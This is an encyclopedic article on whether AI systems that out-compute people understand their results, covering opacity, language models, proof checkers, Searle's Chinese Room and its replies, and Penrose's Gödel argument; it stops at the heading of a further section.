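# Whether AI that out-computes people understands its results, and how people can direct it

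## What is being asked and what understanding can mean

Machine understanding is a topic in philosophy, cognitive science and artificial intelligence (AI) research. It concerns whether a computer system can understand what it works on, such as a language or a theorem, and how anyone could tell. The question is decades old, but it matters more now because AI systems produce results that no person has followed from start to finish. This also raises the practical question of how people can keep directing systems whose reasoning they cannot follow.

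The simplest case is a pocket calculator, which multiplies eight-digit numbers faster than anyone alive and almost never gets one wrong. Few people would say that it understands arithmetic, though people sometimes talk as if it did. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) took such talk as metaphor. In his view, people credit tools with their own intentionality (the property of being about something, as a thought about Paris is about Paris) because they build tools for their own purposes. In the literal sense, he held, an adding machine understands "exactly nothing". He held the same of every computer program, and argued for it with the Chinese Room, a story about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules.

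Anyone who agrees that a calculator doesn't understand arithmetic still has to say what it lacks. One possible answer is that it can't explain why we carry a digit, or tell from "three boxes of twelve" which operation to use, as a child who understands arithmetic can. Another is that nothing in its circuits represents quantity in general. The problem could also be that it has never dealt with anything people count, or that it has no experiences at all. These are separate objections, and a system could overcome one while still being open to the others.

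### Three ways to out-compute people

A machine can out-compute people through speed and scale alone. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The mathematician Steven Strogatz recalled that match in Quanta Magazine's *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?* (2022) and asked whether mathematicians would one day be not just "out-computed, but out-thought". A calculator only out-computes people, since a patient person with enough paper could carry out every step it takes.

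A machine can also reach results that no person had reached. In 2026 an OpenAI system found a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for decades, according to Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*. A new result can still be easy to follow once someone has found it.

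A machine can also reach results by steps that no person can follow. Philosophers call such processes opaque, a term that comes from Paul Humphreys. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) starts from his 2004 discussion of computer simulations, in which a simulation is opaque when most of its steps "are not open to direct inspection and verification". Humphreys later gave a stricter definition, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes. A process is essentially opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent's nature makes it impossible for the agent to know everything in the process that bears on whether to believe the result. Opacity in this sense is relative to the agent, so a process might be opaque to people and transparent to some other machine.

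Something can be opaque simply because it is too long to read. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, has about 17 million lines of code, more than anyone could read. Something can also be opaque because no one knows why it works. Doboszewski and Elder illustrate this with Eric Winsberg's point that the people who build a climate model may not know which of its features account for its successes. Neural networks are opaque in both ways. Anyone with access to one can print out every number in it, but they couldn't tell from those numbers why its answers are right.

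### Language models, written reasoning and proof checkers

Most of the systems now in dispute are large language models. A language model is a neural network, a set of simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how developers train one in two stages. In pretraining, the network processes text that often runs to trillions of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After "To be or not to", for instance, "be" should get the highest probability. An optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. The pretrained network is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions, so posttraining adjusts the weights further, using sample conversations and human rankings of different replies.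 To run the finished model, software gives it some text, picks a likely next token, adds that token to the text and feeds the longer text back in.

Some critics conclude from this that a language model only predicts words, and so cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy. It leaves out posttraining and treats a system's training objective as a complete description of what the system does. They are right that the inference fails, but its failure doesn't show that language models understand.

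Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces before its answer. Each token goes back in as input, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later, as a person uses scratch paper. The model produces this text token by token, just as it produces the answer, while the computation that selects each token happens in the network's internal activity. People can read the text, and it looks like a view of that computation, but only experiments can show how closely the two match.

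A proof checker is a much older style of program. The best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. Mathematicians have adopted it more widely than any rival, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A person or an AI model rewrites a proof as code, and a small part of Lean, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the rules. The kernel makes no statistical guesses. It could contain a bug, so programmers have written independent kernels in several languages, including C++, Rust and Lean itself. The project's website, Lean (2026), lists them. A bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

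The kernel confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person still has to confirm that this statement is the problem mathematicians had in mind. The check also doesn't cover whether a theorem is worth having. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify even that 17 plus 18 equals 35. Lean is like the calculator, though its range is vastly larger. It is extremely reliable, and hardly anyone thinks it understands the theorems it certifies.

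### Which system, and understanding of what

*Machine understanding* (2026), by Chen, Grimm and colleagues from psychology, philosophy and computer science, maps the possible positions. It begins with the commonsense idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. It treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and argues that both should be specified before any debate, whereas the question "Does AI understand mathematics?" specifies neither.

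The system might be a whole class of programs, such as language models in general. It might also be one trained model, that model with access to tools, or the model together with the person working with it. Chen and colleagues allow that a combination can understand something that none of its members does, as when one asks whether the scientific community understands consciousness. A mathematician, a language model and a proof checker working together could be such a combination, and we could then infer little about the model alone from evidence about all three.

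We also need to specify just as carefully what the system is supposed to understand, which could be a theorem, its proof, or the branch of mathematics around it. A system might handle every inference in the proof without understanding why anyone cared about the theorem.

Once the system and its target are settled, the remaining question is what relation between them counts as understanding. On an ability-based account, a system understands its target if it can do things such as explain it, predict it and apply it to new cases. On a model-based account, the system must have the right internal structure, such as a representation of how the target works. Either account can also require a certain causal history, which Chen and colleagues call etiology. Suppose an image classifier sorts a photograph into "class 949". The output doesn't mention fruit, but on this view the label is about strawberries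 because the training images for that class were pictures of strawberries. Either account can also require experience. Chen and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a girl of 13 hears from her mother that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not experienced love, even if she knows the word.

Chen and colleagues think several notions of understanding may be legitimate at once, and they do not choose among them. They think much of the disagreement comes from people using different notions without saying so.

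### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

They try the accounts out on two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a finite table of observations: so far in one second, so far in two. On a certain test it gives the correct distance for 83% of the inputs. EQUATION contains no observations. It computes

d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds it returns 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air friction, which slows real objects down, and so EQUATION gets only 76% of the same test right.

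Two imaginary scientists agree on all of this but disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP, on the view that a test score is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode considers the score indirect evidence at best, and chooses EQUATION because it captures something about how the data arise that the table leaves implicit.

Ability-based accounts need not share Dr Benchmark's preference for LOOK-UP. The table has entries only for whole seconds, so for 2.5 seconds LOOK-UP returns nothing, while EQUATION returns 30.6 metres. Any test covers only part of an ability, so someone who counts generalisation among the relevant abilities can rank EQUATION higher without examining how the programs work. The percentages are also somewhat suspect because they depend on which times the test included. LOOK-UP can be right only about times in its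 table, so at least 83% of the test must have consisted of such times. A test with fewer of them would have reversed the ranking.

On ability-based accounts, it is difficult to know how far to extrapolate from test results. If EQUATION does well on objects falling in a vacuum, does it understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum? More tests narrow this down, but any claim about a general ability goes beyond the tests behind it.

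A model-based account favors EQUATION more directly, because EQUATION contains an explicit rule for how distance depends on time (doubling the time quadruples the distance), while LOOK-UP contains only pairs of numbers. The account would favor EQUATION even if the two programs had identical scores. But its defenders have to say which internal properties count, how to detect them, and how to treat structure that is present but not used. Few people would say a student understood Newton's law of gravitation if the student kept misapplying it, even if a brain scan showed that the student's brain encoded the law.

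The programs' causal histories complicate the comparison. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they connect it to real objects falling through air, which might give it some understanding of a narrow target. The example leaves EQUATION's origins open, but Chen and colleagues reason that its structure and success make it likely that real measurements shaped it at some point. Its target could then be broader, perhaps gravity itself. So people who picture different origins for the two programs may rank them differently, and the experience requirement does not readily distinguish the programs.

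Some philosophers combine the accounts. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands a property of its target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is linked to the target by stable principles, and supports reliable prediction. He argues that current deep learning systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of scientific understanding, partly because what they have learned is only weakly unified.

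The pocket calculator is a problem for anyone who sides with EQUATION. It gives correct sums for pairs of numbers that nobody has ever typed in, because its circuits embody a rule, so it does well by the standards that put EQUATION ahead of LOOK-UP. One could accept this and say that it understands a very narrow target, the addition of numbers up to eight digits. Or one could ask for more, such as answers to questions about what would happen if things were different, or a model that connects with other knowledge. The second reply seems closer to how people use the word "understand". If so, the contrast between LOOK-UP and EQUATION sets a fairly low standard, which is to apply a rule rather than retrieve stored answers. Language models probably meet it in at least some domains. Millière and Buckner point out that the models produce text absent from their training data and that their capacity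 for memorising is limited. The serious disputes are about what understanding requires beyond this standard.

### Performance as evidence

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about whether performance is understanding or only a sign of it, and most arguments about AI test scores involve the same disagreement. A law graduate's bar exam mark is a good sign of legal understanding because, in people, the study that produces the mark usually produces other things too. Chen and colleagues warn that this inference may fail for an AI system, which can earn the mark in a different way. Millière and Buckner make a similar point by distinguishing performance from competence. A model may succeed because the test questions were in its training data, or because it exploits a superficial pattern that correlates with the right answers. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the competence being tested.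 These problems matter even for those who define understanding as an ability, because a score on one test is only a sample of that ability.

### Knowing that and understanding why

A person can know that something is true without understanding why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives Duncan Pritchard's example of someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She now knows the cause, but one would expect her to keep asking questions until she grasps how the moon's pull makes the water rise. Alison Hills describes the missing ability as cognitive control, which means being able to work with the connection between two claims, for example by drawing further inferences from it.

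Philosophers disagree about whether telling someone something can pass on understanding. Myles Burnyeat thought that telling someone when the train leaves passes on knowledge, but that understanding is not normally passed on this way. Stephen Grimm, who co-wrote *Machine understanding*, gives a simple counterexample. If you ask a colleague why she is late and she says "traffic", you understand. The listener needs enough background to use the answer, which is easy to have for traffic but very hard to have for a proof that depends on several branches of advanced mathematics.

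For most of the history of mathematics, a person could check a proof only by following it, so checking a proof and understanding it were closely linked. Proof-checking software has separated the two. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote in November 2026 that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", as reported in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. The distinction applies to machines as much as to people. Finding a correct proof does not show that a model understands why the theorem holds. If no person understands why yet, that is not evidence that the model doesn't either.

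### Who directs the system

Whether an AI system understands its results is a separate question from who directs it, meaning who sets its goals and standards, who may revise them, and who may stop it. People direct calculators completely, though calculators understand little or nothing. A system that understood a great deal might or might not take all its goals from people.

Directing a piece of work doesn't require understanding all of it, either. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with the company's model Claude on the Riemann proof, chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler problem that he already understood. He then conceded that he was not yet expert in the parts that Claude had worked out. Whether people can keep directing work they don't fully understand, with systems more capable than Claude and in fields that have no proof checker, depends on people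 and institutions as well as on what happens inside the systems.

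## The view that running a program is never understanding

On Searle's view, a program that proved theorems would understand them no better than a pocket calculator understands sums. He argued that even a program that performed perfectly at mathematics or conversation wouldn't understand, because running a program is the wrong sort of process to produce understanding.

The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) had proposed a similar thought experiment in his *Monadology*. He imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a person could walk around inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on other parts, but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that no machine could perceive. Searle thought that brains are machines and that they think, so he needed an argument that applied to programs but not to brains.

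### The man in the room

Searle aimed his argument at a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but people infer that he didn't. Schank's program gave the same answer by consulting a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

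Searle imagined doing the program's job by hand. He sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by shape alone. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he hands back answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those just as well. He understands the English but still doesn't know what any of the Chinese means.

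The English questions make the case much stronger. Searle doesn't have to define understanding, because the same man understands English but not Chinese and can compare the two. Searle agreed that understanding comes in degrees (he read French better than German), but he said that he understood no Chinese at all, and that the computer didn't either, since it had nothing that he lacked.

He called his target "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He had no quarrel with "weak AI", which treats computers as tools for studying the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in three steps:

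1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle denied only that anything understands solely because it runs the right program. The popular summary, that AI can never understand, goes well beyond this. He accepted that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that a brain thinks and can be described as running a program. He also accepted that a man-made machine could think if it duplicated the relevant causal powers of the brain, perhaps with a different chemistry. But he never worked out which causal powers matter, so his view gives no way to check whether particular hardware has them.

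### Does the whole room understand?

The systems reply is the most common objection. Its defenders agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say he is one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. He corresponds to a computer's processor, and nobody had claimed that the processor understands. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system.

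Searle answered with a version of the example in which the man memorises the rules and does every calculation in his head, so he no longer needs the room. The man now contains the entire system but still doesn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Searle inferred that the system doesn't understand either, "because there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him".

That inference is weak, because a person can contain something that does what the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland, whose criticisms the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, points out that when someone catches a cricket ball, parts of their brain solve equations that the catcher may be unable to solve. Turing's "paper machine" of 1948 raises the same problem. Turing wrote out a chess program in English for a person to follow, and the person needn't know chess, or even that the symbols are moves.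 If someone who didn't know chess memorised the program and won a game with it, it would seem natural to say that some good chess had been played.

Searle's second, better answer was to ask what independent reason there is to believe that the memorised system understands. As far as he could tell, the only reason was that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough was the question in dispute. He added that if input, output and a program in between were enough, his stomach would understand too, since one can describe digestion as information processing. The comparison is poor because a stomach can't answer questions in Chinese. But he was right that the systems reply doesn't establish understanding. It shows only that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the system understands. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes the related objection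 that the major replies dispute who or what in the room understands without defining understanding.

Some critics go further and separate the one who understands from the physical system. On the virtual mind reply, which Marvin Minsky and others proposed in 1980, running the program might create a new mind that is neither the man nor the man plus his rulebook. The philosopher David Cole supports this by pointing out that if someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply won't give Searle's height or Searle's breakfast. Cole also imagines a program that answers in Chinese as one person and in Korean as another, with different memories and each denying any knowledge of the other's language, so the one operator can't be identical with both.

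Searle considered something similar in 1980, when he discussed a Chinese "subsystem" inside the man. He replied that the subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But that is what the man knows, and the question was about someone other than him. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks Searle never adequately answered this objection. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose found it implausible that such disembodied understanding could exist without affecting the operator's consciousness.

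Cole's examples show that the man isn't the author of the answers in any ordinary sense, but not that the author is a mind. A novelist can write two characters with incompatible memories, and neither character understands anything. Cole's case is easier to imagine now that a language model can produce replies for two invented people in one conversation, but the same doubt applies to the model. At this point both sides can rely only on their sense of what is plausible.

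### Simulated brains and other minds

Suppose the program, instead of consulting scripts about restaurants, simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker answering questions. Defenders of this brain simulator reply think it absurd to say that the speaker understands and the simulation doesn't, when the same pattern of activity occurs in both.

Searle first remarked that simulating the brain was an odd thing for a believer in strong AI to propose, because the attraction of strong AI was that one could study the mind without studying the brain. He then imagined the man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, so that Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle found it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He said the simulation copies the formal pattern of the neurons' firings but leaves out the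 brain's power to cause mental states.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Searle's water-pipe example relies on different evidence from his original room. In the room, he could report that he didn't understand. Nobody can report from the pipes' point of view, so the example relies on the intuition that waterworks don't understand, as Leibniz's mill did. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that the same intuition would rule out brains, since they work by shifting concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. Searle would reply that we know brains understand. That is true, but it means we can't trust our intuitions about which mechanisms look capable of understanding.

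Another reply to Searle is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a man's neurons, one at a time, with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wrote that Searle's view seems to imply that the man would keep talking as before but at some stage stop meaning anything by it. This is uncomfortable for Searle because neither the man's behaviour nor his own reports would reveal the change. It isn't a contradiction, though, since someone who believes that biology matters can accept that meaning would fade unnoticed. Anyone who finds that incredible already believes that organisation is what matters.

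According to the other minds reply, we believe that other people understand Chinese because of how they behave, so to be consistent we must say the same of a computer that behaves as well as they do. Searle answered briefly that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, and that how we know they understand is a separate question.

Searle was right to separate the evidence for understanding from understanding itself. Smoke is good evidence of fire, but we shouldn't define fire as smoke. He also argued that behaviour is stronger evidence in some cases than in others. We credit dogs and apes with mental states, he said, because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do and because they are made of similar stuff to us. He thought we would at first do the same for a robot that behaved like a person, but would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted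 for its behaviour.

A problem with this view is that it can make understanding undetectable. If a system without understanding could behave identically in every circumstance, no test of behaviour could distinguish it from one that understands. Critics add that natural selection works on what organisms do, so it could not have favoured real understanding over an equally good imitation, which would make it puzzling that understanding evolved at all. This second objection seems weaker than it first appears, because evolution needs only a mechanism that works and is available. Hearts evolved although an electric pump would also move blood, and understanding might similarly be the way animal brains happen to produce intelligent behaviour.

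### From syntax to semantics

Searle came to regard the room as an illustration of a more general argument. He published it in 1984 in this form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it:

1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantic content nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

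Formal logic makes the claim about syntax look almost undeniable. A logician chooses symbols and rules for rearranging them. The rules refer only to the shapes of the symbols. The logician may assign meanings to the symbols in a separate step, but the rules don't determine which meanings to assign.

A running computer, unlike a logician's formal system, is a physical machine whose states cause other states. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, makes the point with a parody. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. That reasoning fails because someone who follows a recipe acts on flour and eggs. In the same way, a computer running a program has causal powers that the program's text alone lacks.

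Searle had anticipated this. The same program can run on silicon, on water pipes or on an English speaker in a room, and he thought it obvious that the pipes and the English speaker don't understand Chinese. He concluded that the physical details of a particular computer can't produce understanding unless they contribute something besides running the program. This answers anyone who thinks electronics is special. But most of his critics think understanding depends on the causal organisation that all these versions share, and his reply to them only repeats his intuition that the pipes don't understand.

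Another problem is that the word "formal" is ambiguous. Calling a program formal might mean that one can state its rules without mentioning what the symbols mean, or it might mean that the symbols have no meaning. Georges Rey, another philosopher in the dispute, points out that the first doesn't imply the second. A clerk can file letters by postcode without reading them, and the letters still have contents. Programs are formal in the first sense, but the argument works only if they are formal in the second. The critics have the stronger case here, though they still need to explain where the meaning would come from. Some say it comes from the relations among a system's internal states, so that a state represents kiwis because of its links to states for "bird" and "flightless". Others say it comes from causal connections with actual kiwis, a proposal that Searle rejected when people made it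 about computers inside robots.

In the 1990s Searle added that computation isn't a physical property, because an observer can assign a computational interpretation to anything. He suggested that the molecules in a wall might be running the word processor WordStar under some description. Ned Block and Chalmers replied that a computer, unlike the wall, would still have gone through the right states if its input had been different. If you press another key, WordStar shows another letter. No fixed labelling of moving molecules provides the right response to each possible input, so the wall isn't running WordStar.

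Searle also liked to say that a simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a program that simulates a mathematician writing a correct proof has produced a correct proof, so the two sides disagree only about whether anything understood it.

### Speed and computing power

According to Searle's argument, more computing power would not produce understanding. A more powerful computer manipulates more symbols in less time, and the man in the room wouldn't learn Chinese by working faster. Several critics think the example persuades people only because the man is so slow.

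The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argued against this view in 1990 with a thought experiment called the "luminous room". James Clerk Maxwell's theory holds that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Suppose a sceptic waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light and declares the theory false. The sceptic has made electromagnetic waves, but they oscillate only a few times a second, while visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second. Steven Pinker applies this to the Chinese Room, arguing that Searle has slowed the computation down so far that we no longer recognise it as understanding.

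The comparison shows that failing to notice something in a slowed-down case proves little, but it can't show that the slow room understands. Physicists had a theory that connected magnets with light, and they could detect waves that nobody can see. Nobody has a comparable theory of understanding, or an instrument that would detect it in a slow room. The Churchlands agreed that the Chinese Room doesn't understand. They thought it used the wrong kind of computation, and that something more like a brain's network might do better.

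The room is slower than most readers imagine. To produce one token, a language model does about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter (each weight that it uses for that token). For a model with 100 billion active parameters, that is

2 × 100 billion = 200 billion operations per token.

A person who did one operation a second without sleeping would need more than 6,300 years to produce a single token. A reply of fifty tokens would take over 300,000 years, about as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Reading through the weights once, at one a second, would take some 3,200 years, so nobody could realistically memorise the system and take it outdoors.

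More people would speed up the calculation. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 students in a stadium pass numbers to one another for four hours. They learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Those students would need about four and a half years to compute each token of the language model's output. Eight billion people, losing no time between steps, would need 25 seconds. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need a fifth of a millisecond.

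The arithmetic is the same in every case, so anyone who says that the machine understands and the stadium doesn't, purely because the machine is faster, must treat speed as part of understanding. Daniel Dennett comes close to this view about intelligence. He holds that speed is "of the essence" because an animal that thinks too slowly gets eaten. Maudlin disagrees about thought in general, and he seems to be right about understanding. A mathematician who takes ten years to see why a theorem holds may understand it as well as one who takes a day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

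So Searle is right that speed alone adds no understanding. But the man's ignorance, which is Searle's main evidence, proves very little at this scale. A man who does one multiplication out of 200 billion would not know what the whole calculation was about, whether or not it amounted to understanding.

Computing power can also matter indirectly, by allowing different programs. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* points out that people outside the room could ask, in Chinese, for the sum of 7,823 and 4,567, or any other two numbers. Storing every answer soon becomes impractical, since a table for adding any two eight-digit numbers would need about eight quadrillion entries. Any rulebook of a practical size must therefore contain a method for adding, which makes it more like EQUATION than LOOK-UP, and less like Block's imaginary machine, which stores every possible conversation in advance.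 Searle could accept all of this, since he thought no method would be enough for understanding. But the rulebook's methods matter a great deal to those who think understanding depends on the kind of processing.

### Networks that nobody wrote as rules

Programs can now converse in Chinese, so an objection that the computer scientist Robert Damper made to the Chinese Room in 2001 no longer holds. He dismissed it as science fiction because no program could hold such a conversation and nothing suggested that one soon would. But today's programs don't resemble Schank's, because his group wrote the scripts by hand, whereas a language model's weights come from training.

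Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that this difference defeats Searle's argument. During training, a model assigns each word a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. In a toy version with two dimensions, lethality and speed, "rattlesnake" might be at (8, 3) and "tiger" at (10, 10). Words with similar meanings end up close together, with "shoe" nearer to "boot" than to "tree", and the model uses these positions to work out its replies. The rulebook in Searle's story contained nothing like this and only converted shapes into other shapes. Searle said that computers have "only a syntax but no semantics", and Nonzero concludes that this is no longer true.

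Searle could reply that the man could run the trained network too. He would multiply and add for thousands of years and see only numbers, and in the toy example a person labelled the axes "lethality" and "speed". Searle used this strategy in 1990 against the neural networks of the time, replacing the room with a gym full of English speakers who each did the work of one node. The three-step argument therefore applies to trained networks, but it still has the gap that the systems reply exposed, because the man's failure to see meaning in the numbers doesn't show that the numbers, in use, represent nothing. The need for a person to supply the labels doesn't show this either, since neuroscientists also have to supply them when they work out what a neuron responds to.

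Training does raise a problem for another of Searle's claims. He wrote that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is solely in the minds of the people who program them and use them. That was easy to believe of Schank's program, because somebody at Yale had written down what they knew about restaurants. But nobody has ever had the whole Riemann proof in mind, so it is hard to say who gives a step deep inside it its meaning. Searle could answer that it is enough for mathematicians to have fixed what the symbols of the proof language mean, just as a calculator's display means a number that nobody had worked out before. This answer seems adequate for the printed proof but less convincing for the process that found it, because nobody set up conventions for what the network's internal states mean.

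Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, defends the sceptical side without relying on the Chinese room argument. He imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose, but doesn't grasp the meaning an Egyptologist would find in the signs. So even a conscious language model might not understand its own words. To understand them, on his account, it would need commitment to how things are, with beliefs that can be right or wrong for the system itself. He adds that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would produce fluent nonsense, which he takes to show that statistical structure is different from meaning.

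The hieroglyph example does show that consciousness and purpose aren't enough for understanding. The nonsense example shows less, because a model trained on ordinary text can tell you whether the man ate the burned hamburger, and a model trained on nonsense couldn't. The first model must have learned something that the second lacks, and whether that counts as meaning is the question at issue. The requirement that a system have beliefs that can be wrong for the system itself is also hard to apply. When a proof checker rejects a model's proof and the model repairs it, the model is responding to an error. Krzanowski can say that the standard of correctness still belongs to the people who chose the checker, but he would then have to explain why a student's standards, which came from teachers, belong to the student.

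Much of this disagreement concerns what "semantics" covers. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes five positions. They differ on whether plain language models have semantics or only chatbots trained further on feedback do, whether meaning lies in inferences between sentences or in reference to things, and whether internal or external causes give words their reference. Someone could reasonably hold that a model grasps what follows from "this is a tiger" even though its word "tiger" doesn't refer to tigers. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey of the field, still calls researchers "deeply divided" over whether language models understand what they read and write.

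A model's statements about itself don't help settle whether it understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT answered yes in 2024 when asked whether it understood English words. A few minutes later, its reply to a question about Searle stated that it lacked "genuine comprehension". People have written both kinds of sentence many times, so training on their text could produce either one whether or not the model understands.

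If the three-step argument applies to trained networks but doesn't settle whether they understand, we still have to find out what their internal states do. Searle stipulated that his rulebook contained only rules about shapes, but we have to examine a real network to learn what it contains, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) does.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel

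Searle allowed that a program might match everything people do, but Penrose denied it. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that mathematical understanding is not computable, meaning that no program could reproduce it. The philosopher John Lucas had published a similar argument in 1961.

Both build on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It concerns any formal system F, a set of axioms with mechanical rules of proof, that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F proved G, it could also verify that the proof existed and so prove the negation of G, which would make F inconsistent. So a consistent F doesn't prove G, which means that G is true.

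Penrose's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures exactly the mathematics that people can come to know by reasoning.
2. People can see that F is sound, and therefore consistent.
3. So people can see that G is true.
4. F does not prove G.
5. So people can know something that F doesn't capture, which contradicts the supposition.

Since any program for proving theorems corresponds to some such system, Penrose concluded that no program captures mathematical understanding.

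The standard reply is that people may be unable to see that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G is true. The usual systems of arithmetic can prove that conditional about themselves, so a machine can get as far as people can. To conclude that G is true, one must also know that F is consistent, and nobody knows that human mathematical reasoning is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege built his life's work on axioms he found evident, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Penrose answered that mathematicians correct such mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they would accept after ideal reflection. But a program might also describe how they correct mistakes, and one would then need to know that the corrected results never contradict each other.

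Even if human reasoning is consistent, people might not be able to tell. A formal system that matched a mathematician's abilities could be as long and unreadable as a language model's weights, in which case the mathematician wouldn't recognise it as a description of their own thinking, let alone see that it was sound. The critics have the stronger argument here, but it shows only that Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out mathematical understanding being computable, not that it is computable.

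The AI proofs of 2026 have only limited bearing on Penrose's view. Given far more time than the universe offers, a program that tried every possible proof in order of length would eventually prove any theorem that Lean can certify. Penrose never denied this, so a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute him, though it does refute a looser idea his books encouraged in some readers, that finding a deep proof takes a kind of insight no computer could replace. Whether the models understand their proofs is a separate question, because Penrose's argument and the reply to it are both about which truths a system can reach.

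Gödel's incompleteness theorems would be more relevant if people regularly established results beyond every formal system they can write down, but as far as anyone knows, they don't. Mathematicians can formalise almost all published proofs in a few standard systems. They also believe that those systems are consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. But they believe it largely because the axioms seem right and decades of use have turned up no contradiction, and a language model can give the same reasons. A model that uses Lean isn't confined to Lean's formal system either, because the model can propose new axioms or make mistakes, much as people do.

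### What philosophers think

Most philosophers side with Searle about the room itself. In a survey of philosophers who publish in English, about 1,030 people answered a question on the Chinese Room. Of these, 67% accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", 18% chose "understands", and 15% gave some other answer. Only 23% of the philosophers in the target group completed the survey, which closed in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

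The question was about the room, and a philosopher can deny that the room understands while rejecting Searle's conclusion about programs, as the Churchlands did. The same survey asked which kinds of beings have some conscious members. Only 3% accepted or leaned towards including the AI systems of 2020, but 39% did so for future AI systems, and 27% ruled those out. Searle could also have included future systems if their hardware had the right causal powers.

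## The view that understanding needs contact with the world

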